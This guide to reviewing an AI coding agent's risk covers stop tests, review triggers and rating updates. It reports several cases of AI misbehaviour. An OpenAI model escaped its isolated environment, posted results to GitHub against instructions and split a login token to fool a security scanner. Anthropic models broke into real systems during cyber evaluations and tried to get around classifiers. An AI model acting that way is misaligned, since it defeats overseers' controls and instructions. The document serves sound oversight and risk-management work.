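A control that worked in October may no longer work in January. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Reviewers should therefore repeat the tests behind the rating, including attempts at forbidden actions, and use some new cases that nobody can prepare for.

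The stop mechanism needs particular attention because nobody uses it in normal work. To test it, the head of security starts a harmless run and, without warning, tells the engineer on call to stop it. The test measures the time until the agent's last action and checks that the scheduler does not start the agent again the next night.

Cancelling an agent's credential may not stop it immediately. Some organisations can revoke credentials at once but need longer to end an agent's session, according to *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026), which covers a survey by the identity security company Delinea. If an agent acts every ten seconds, a five-minute delay allows 30 more actions. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) recommend formal guarantees about how agents can be interrupted in *AGENTSAFE*, their proposed framework for governing agents. The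 nightly agent's company sets a limit of one minute and will allow no more unattended runs if the test takes longer.

### Whether the use is still worth its risk

An agent can stay within the risk tolerance and still not be worth running. The reviewers should ask whether the company would approve the same use today, given what it now knows about the benefits, the expected loss, the cost of oversight and the alternatives.

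Suppose the nightly agent saves $200,000 of engineers' time a year, with an expected loss of $40,000 and a cost of $30,000 for tests and log reading. The net benefit is $130,000. Upgrades to libraries that handle passwords account for only $5,000 of the savings but $15,000 of the expected loss, so the company should stop using the agent for those upgrades and keep its other uses. Even a large benefit cannot justify a risk above the company's tolerance.

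### How often to review

Laws and standards may set a minimum, but the right interval between checks depends on how much harm could occur before the next one. If the nightly agent's isolation stopped working, the expected number of harmful events from overeager actions would rise from 0.07 to 1.7 a year. A fault that starts at a random time lasts, on average, half the interval between tests. The company could expect about 0.2 harmful events before a quarterly test found the fault, and 0.85 before a yearly one. Testing every night would prevent nearly all of these events. The company should automate any check that a program can do and leave the quarterly review for matters that need judgement.

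Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of its agent's simplest IT requests every two weeks. IMDA does not give the sample size. If it were 50 actions, an error that occurs in 1% of actions would have a 39% chance of appearing in any one audit, and it would take six audits, or 12 weeks, to have a 95% chance of finding it. For an error in 0.1% of actions, reaching 95% would take more than two years. Such delays are tolerable for reversible mistakes, but these audits would be a poor way to look for rare data leaks.

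The reviewer at Dayos reads a record of how the agent classified each request and how confident it was. The confidence score could help the reviewer choose which actions to read, although it would not reveal mistakes made with high confidence. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so reviewers should also check what happened.

Reviewing too often can make each review worse. In its history of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that in 2024 it finished a set of model evaluations three days past a three-month deadline because its teams were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was also more convenient for Anthropic, but a company that cannot finish its tests in time must either review less often or accept lower-quality reviews.

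### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover catastrophic risks from whole families of models, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems, but the process is similar to the review of a single agent. For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It then explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

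In each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, decisions to use certain models internally during that time, and any safety goals it missed. A small company could copy this requirement directly by starting each review with the promises from the previous one.

The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered the period up to 15 July. According to the commentary that mentioned the classifier gap, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The policy allows the evidence to be up to 30 days old at publication. The blogger thezvi (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed acceptable a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

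### Independent reviewers

Anthropic's experts write the Risk Reports, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve them. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the published version omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review. As thezvi points out, it had not done so for the August report.

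Reviewers receive a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they protect confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

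METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable, finding the evidence generally clear but suggesting further analysis in places. These different verdicts suggest that METR was not simply approving whatever it received. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which calls for periodic outside assessments of how all developers use AI internally.

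Hiring an outside organisation to review one maintenance agent would be excessive. The company can get much of the benefit of an outside review if the head of security chooses the logs and designs the tests. The agent's builders would probably test only for failures they had already thought of.

### When reviews become paperwork

The main objection to periodic reviews is that managers sign a form every quarter while agents keep their broad access. Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, complains that AI governance exists on paper without enforcement. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Governance Framework for Identity* describes one way this happens. Managers receive lists of accounts without being told what the accounts are for, and have to certify permissions they neither requested nor understand.

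Four surveys from 2026 suggest that the problem is common. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers one that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates did for the security company Cequence. Help Net Security reported the other three, one of which appears to come from Illumio.

| Original publisher | People surveyed | Policy or confidence | Practice |
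|---|---|---|---|
| Delinea | IT and security leaders | 99.7% have a formal policy on the data AI may access | 42% cannot automatically remove access when a session ends |
| Apparently Illumio | 1,100 decision-makers | 84% claim to see how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action |
| Enterprise Management Associates, for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | 48.5% are very confident that agents have no excess access | 32.7% give agents only the access they need |
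| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 professionals | 57% have moderate or high confidence that agents' access is appropriate | Most agree that agents often get more access than they need |

The published figures show that a formal policy or a confident manager is poor evidence that an agent's access is under control. They cannot show that reviews are useless, because none of them compares organisations that review their agents with those that don't. Delinea, Illumio and Cequence sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise these gaps. The answers are also self-reported, and differences in wording may explain part of each gap.

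The Cequence survey also found that 37.6% of organisations use periodic policy reviews to check what agents are authorised to do, while 34.2% check at the moment of each action. A quarterly review should confirm that the checks on each action work and that the permissions behind them are still right, but it cannot replace those checks.

A working review leads the company to remove permissions, change ratings in either direction and sometimes stop a use. Anthropic's higher rating in August is one such result. If several reviews in a row change nothing while the agent's model and tools keep changing, the reviewers are probably just signing forms. These results should not become targets, though, because a team could meet a target by adding useless permissions and removing them later. A better test is to give the agent a harmless permission it does not need, or put a known failure in the logs,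 and see whether the reviewers find it.

Expiry dates on permissions also help. Nandakumara says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". If every permission expires on the review date unless somebody renews it, the agent loses access when people neglect the review.

### An agenda for the nightly agent

The head of security leads the review on 5 January 2027, the head of engineering presents the evidence, and the chief operating officer decides on any medium risks. The thresholds in the table come from the company's rating bands and apply only if the other estimates in the register stay the same.

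| Item | Evidence | Finding that requires a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Promises from October | Results of the three conditions in the register | A result is missing: do not renew the medium risks |
| 2. Agents and owners | Register compared with credentials, scheduled jobs and supplier bills | An agent has no owner: suspend it |
| 3. Permissions | Exported permissions with dates of last use; approval rules in the settings file | A permission is unused or too broad: remove or narrow it |
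| 4. Changes | Versions of the model, classifier, tools and settings on 5 October and today | A change is unrecorded: repeat the affected tests before renewing |
| 5. Run logs | All runs with warning signs, 175 others chosen at random, and any that the AI reviewer flagged | A failure caused no alert: add an alert and update the register |
| 6. Blocks, near misses and incidents | Engineers' verdicts on every block; response times | Four or more confirmed overeager attempts: raise that risk to medium. Only the classifier prevented severe harm: add a hard limit |
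| 7. Controls | New forbidden actions, attacks written for this agent and bad libraries placed among its proposals | The classifier misses over 20% of credential attacks, or engineers miss over half of the bad libraries: rate the risk high and stop unattended runs |
| 8. Stop mechanism | Unannounced test during a harmless run | The agent acts for more than one minute after the order to stop: no unattended runs until a new test succeeds |
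| 9. Value | Savings, expected loss and oversight costs for each type of task | A task costs more than it saves: stop using the agent for it |
| 10. Decision | Signed list of permissions removed, ratings changed and uses stopped, with the next review date | No decision by the end of the day: the acceptance lapses and the agent does not run that night |

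## When a rating must change between reviews

A quarterly review can miss a change that takes effect in a day. Suppose an engineer gives the nightly agent a credential for the customer database on 6 October, the day after the company accepted the agent's risks, so that it can repair one failing test. The register lists deletion of the database at 0.0005 events a year because the agent could not open it. With the new credential, the estimate returns to its level before controls, 0.05 a year. The risk is now a hundred times higher and its rating has gone from low to high, but the next review is three months away. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

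IMDA advises organisations to reassess an agent when they detect an anomaly, and to restrict it further if necessary. Version 1.5 of its framework added recommendations on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system. An organisation can prepare by listing its review triggers, the events that require a new rating before the next scheduled review.

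### Triggers and thresholds

Each trigger needs a threshold that anyone can check. People can argue for weeks about whether a model has changed significantly, but not about whether its version number matches the register. The company expands the triggers in its register into this list:

| What changes | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model or action classifier | Any version other than the one in the register | Keep the old version until the new one has a rating; suspend the agent if the supplier has already switched |
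| Tool, data source or type of task | Any that the register does not list | Keep it out of use until it has a rating |
| Credential or permission | Access to any system that the register does not list | Suspend |
| Default setting or approval rule | Any difference from the recorded settings | Suspend |
| Amount of work | Runs, or actions per run, 50% above the rated number | New rating within two weeks |
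| Controls | One failed check of isolation, database access or the stop mechanism | Suspend |
| Logs | One night without a complete log | Suspend |
| Dangerous attempts | Three that engineers confirm in a month | New rating within a week |
| Harmful events | One | Suspend |
| Outside news | A published way around a control that the agent uses | Test it the same day; suspend if it works |

The company suspends the agent when a control behind the rating may have stopped working, or when the agent can reach something that nobody has rated. Suspension causes little disruption here because most library updates can wait a few days, and an engineer can install an urgent one by hand. Stopping an agent that manages hospital appointments could do harm, so its owner should prepare a fallback, such as reverting to the previous version or requiring human approval.

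A threshold should be low enough to catch a real change without causing frequent false alarms. If the nightly agent makes ten dangerous attempts a year, the classifier should block about 0.7 a month. A threshold of three blocks a month would then be reached by chance in about 3% of months, or once every two and a half years. If the number of attempts tripled, blocks would reach the threshold in about a third of months, so the company would usually learn of the change within a few months. A threshold of two would catch the change sooner but cause a false alarm almost twice a year.

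Suppliers may update their products every few weeks, and a full assessment each time would soon become a formality. As a first step, the company can automatically run its isolation and forbidden-action tests on every new version. If the results are at least as good as those in the register, the head of security can confirm the old rating; otherwise, the new version needs a full assessment.

### When a supplier changes the default

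Anthropic gave customers a week's notice, on 7 August 2026, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock still had to turn it on themselves, but Anthropic planned to change that the following month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the next week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

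The change raised or lowered a customer's risk depending on the approval rule it replaced. Developers who had been approving prompts out of habit probably became safer. But in headless runs under Manual mode, Claude Code denied any action that needed approval, whereas under auto mode the agent can do whatever the classifier allows. Anthropic's tests compared auto mode with people answering prompts, so they do not show that auto mode is safer than automatic refusal.

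Anthropic's announcement refers to new sessions but does not mention headless runs separately. An organisation that uses headless runs should find out which rule they follow by starting a harmless run that needs approval for one action. Administrators can also set the default in centrally managed settings, or disable auto mode, so that the rule changes only when they change it.

The company running the nightly agent had already chosen the classifier, so the new default does not affect its agent. But Anthropic has also changed the classifier. For example, it now receives information about unsaved work in a code repository before it judges a command that could discard that work. Such changes probably reduce the miss rate. The 17% in the register comes from an older version, but the company should run its own tests before recording a lower figure.

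### One event compared with one quiet quarter

A harmful event is also evidence of how often such events happen. To see how much one event should change an estimate, the company goes back to its original figure for overeager actions, 0.34 harmful events a year, from before it narrowed the agent's permissions. It gives this figure the same weight as having seen one event in 2.94 years, because 1 ÷ 2.94 is 0.34. It then adds what it observes:

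new estimate = (1 + events observed) ÷ (2.94 + years observed)

Statisticians call this a gamma-Poisson update. It assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate.

| Next quarter | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful event | 2 ÷ 3.19 | 0.63 a year |
| No harmful events | 1 ÷ 3.19 | 0.31 a year |

One event nearly doubles the estimate, while a quiet quarter lowers it by only 8%, because the company expected a quiet quarter anyway. At 0.34 events a year, 92% of quarters would pass without an event. At twice that rate, 84% still would, so a quiet quarter is only weak evidence for the lower rate. An event is much stronger evidence for the higher rate, because the chance of one in a quarter is about 16% at that rate and 8% at the lower one.

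Small decreases in the estimate are common and large increases are rare, so they cancel out on average and do not bias it towards pessimism. However, after one event, the company would need eleven quiet quarters to bring the estimate back to 0.34.

The effect of a new event also depends on the weight given to the earlier estimate. If the company had based its estimate of 0.34 events a year on ten events in 29.4 years of similar work, one more event would raise it only to 0.37. The lighter weight is appropriate because the company guessed two of the inputs. It should reduce the weight further after a change of model, because its earlier experience came from a different system.

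The same method works for the current estimate of 0.07 events per year, or one event in 14.3 years. An event in the next quarter would raise the estimate to 0.14 and change the rating from low to medium. A quarter with no events would leave the estimate at 0.07 after rounding.

### When the cause matters more than the count

At 0.63 events a year, the original risk would still be medium, so the company could restart the agent if it considered only the number of events. But the formula assumes a steady rate, and the event may be the first sign that the rate has changed. If an engineer finds that somebody switched off the isolation, the company should expect 1.7 events a year, which is a high risk. Past averages are also irrelevant if an attacker has found an instruction that reliably gets past the classifier.

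The count can also overstate the risk if the company has fixed the cause. For example, if the agent used a permission that the company has since removed, the same event cannot happen again, and there is little reason to keep the estimate doubled for years. The company should still keep the higher figure until tests confirm the repair.

The first explanation of an event may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins during its cyber evaluations as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic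 now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

These explanations call for different repairs. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so closing the internet connection deals with the immediate cause, but the models would remain a risk wherever isolation failed again. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Although Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, they suggest that replacing the model would reduce the problem without removing it.

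### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and resumed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub, following the instructions for a public benchmark. In another case, it split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

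Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity.

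Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum, but it cannot show how the safeguards handle new ones. OpenAI does not publish the number of replays or the share the safeguards caught, and it notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out first. In a risk register, its severity should depend on what it would have done if it had run.

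OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access had returned. The same day, it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. That attack came from an evaluation, so the statement about internal use may well be accurate. But internal use was only one of the ways OpenAI was running its agents, and a good record there is weak evidence about how they behave in other settings.

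Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, after its own incidents, the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones, then resumed in stages. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task was solvable.

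Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks that reward a model for success) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier. Resuming in stages is a good approach because low-risk work can restart while the rest meets stricter conditions.

An earlier pause showed the value of checking each item separately. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairing them. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long.

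### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) rates the alignment risk as very low. The rating covers the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models, not just Opus 5, will substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes. Anthropic's reasons are that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, has no more worrying alignment properties than that model, and has shown no ability to act covertly that would reduce confidence in the assessment. During internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

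Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The earlier rating became out of date without requiring a change to Opus 5. Anthropic had discovered its own incidents on the day it published the Opus 5 card, and the card's update on alignment risk does not mention them.

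The July and August ratings are similar enough to compare, since both cover Anthropic's models as a group and harm from misaligned actions. The change means Anthropic now thinks the overall risk is higher, but it does not show that any later model is less safe than Opus 5. Each system card explains how a new model changes the latest overall assessment, so a model released after August, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September, would start from "low" even if its own behaviour had improved.

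Such broad labels can also hide a change in risk. In its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the same label while describing the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The nightly agent's company makes such changes visible by recording the estimated number of events beside each rating.

### What to show before resuming

Before the nightly agent resumes after a harmful event, the head of engineering must explain the cause using logs, and the head of security must agree with the explanation. The company then tests the repaired controls by repeating the event, with variations, on harmless stand-ins for the real systems. If the rating depends on isolation missing at most 4% of such actions, the company needs about 75 tests without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence. It chooses the number of tests in advance so that nobody can stop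 when the results look good.

The company must also show that each control is running on the agent's actual work. The classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in August lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A classifier that performs perfectly in tests provides no protection if nobody has connected it to the traffic it is supposed to check. Sending a harmless test action through the live system every night would reveal such a gap.

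The engineers should search old logs for the same cause, and widen the search if the first one was incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of runs with internet access. After identifying the missing runs in August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during one of them, in January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity. The January case meant that the earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months instead of three.

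If the evidence is adequate, the agent can return with ten runs a night while an engineer watches. Two weeks of this would produce only 100 runs, which is enough to reveal a common failure while the engineer can stop it, but too few to show that a rare one has gone away. The chief operating officer then decides whether to restore the full schedule. If the cause remains unknown, the agent stays suspended or the company removes the access that made the harm possible.

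Lowering a rating without an incident requires similar evidence. The company should be able to name a new hard limit, a better test result or a measured input that replaced a guess.

### Pressure to lower the rating

The nightly agent saves $200,000 of engineers' time a year, or $800 a night, so suspending it for ten nights would cost up to $8,000, though much of the lost work would only be delayed. If the company knew what was wrong, an engineer could reasonably question the suspension, because the expected loss from overeager actions over those nights would be only about $4,000 even with the isolation switched off. But if the cause were unknown and added even a 1.4% chance of a stolen credential, with a typical loss of $300,000, suspending the agent would be cheaper than running it.

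Suppliers also make looser supervision attractive. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's extra computing on several plans, and says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. The figure doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, since those users may already have been more productive, but it will still make a return to manual approval hard to defend when budgets are set.

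People who have dismissed many false alarms are more likely to dismiss a real one, as Anthropic's reviewers did. The interruptions from stricter controls can also lead people to avoid those controls altogether. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks. OpenAI deliberately made its new safeguards conservative at first and has since tuned them to interrupt less. Such adjustments are reasonable if the company repeats the original tests after each one.

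A run of quiet months is probably the most persuasive argument for a lower rating, but it is often the weakest. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence against rising risk when models are becoming more capable. It may also mean that nobody was looking for incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught its incidents. If the nightly agent's company would notice only half of all harmful events, a quarter with none reported would count as half a quarter of evidence and lower the estimate only from 0.34 to 0.33.

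Even with perfect detection, the company would need about seven years without an incident to lower that estimate to 0.1 and the rating from medium to low. It achieved both much faster by narrowing the agent's permissions and testing again.
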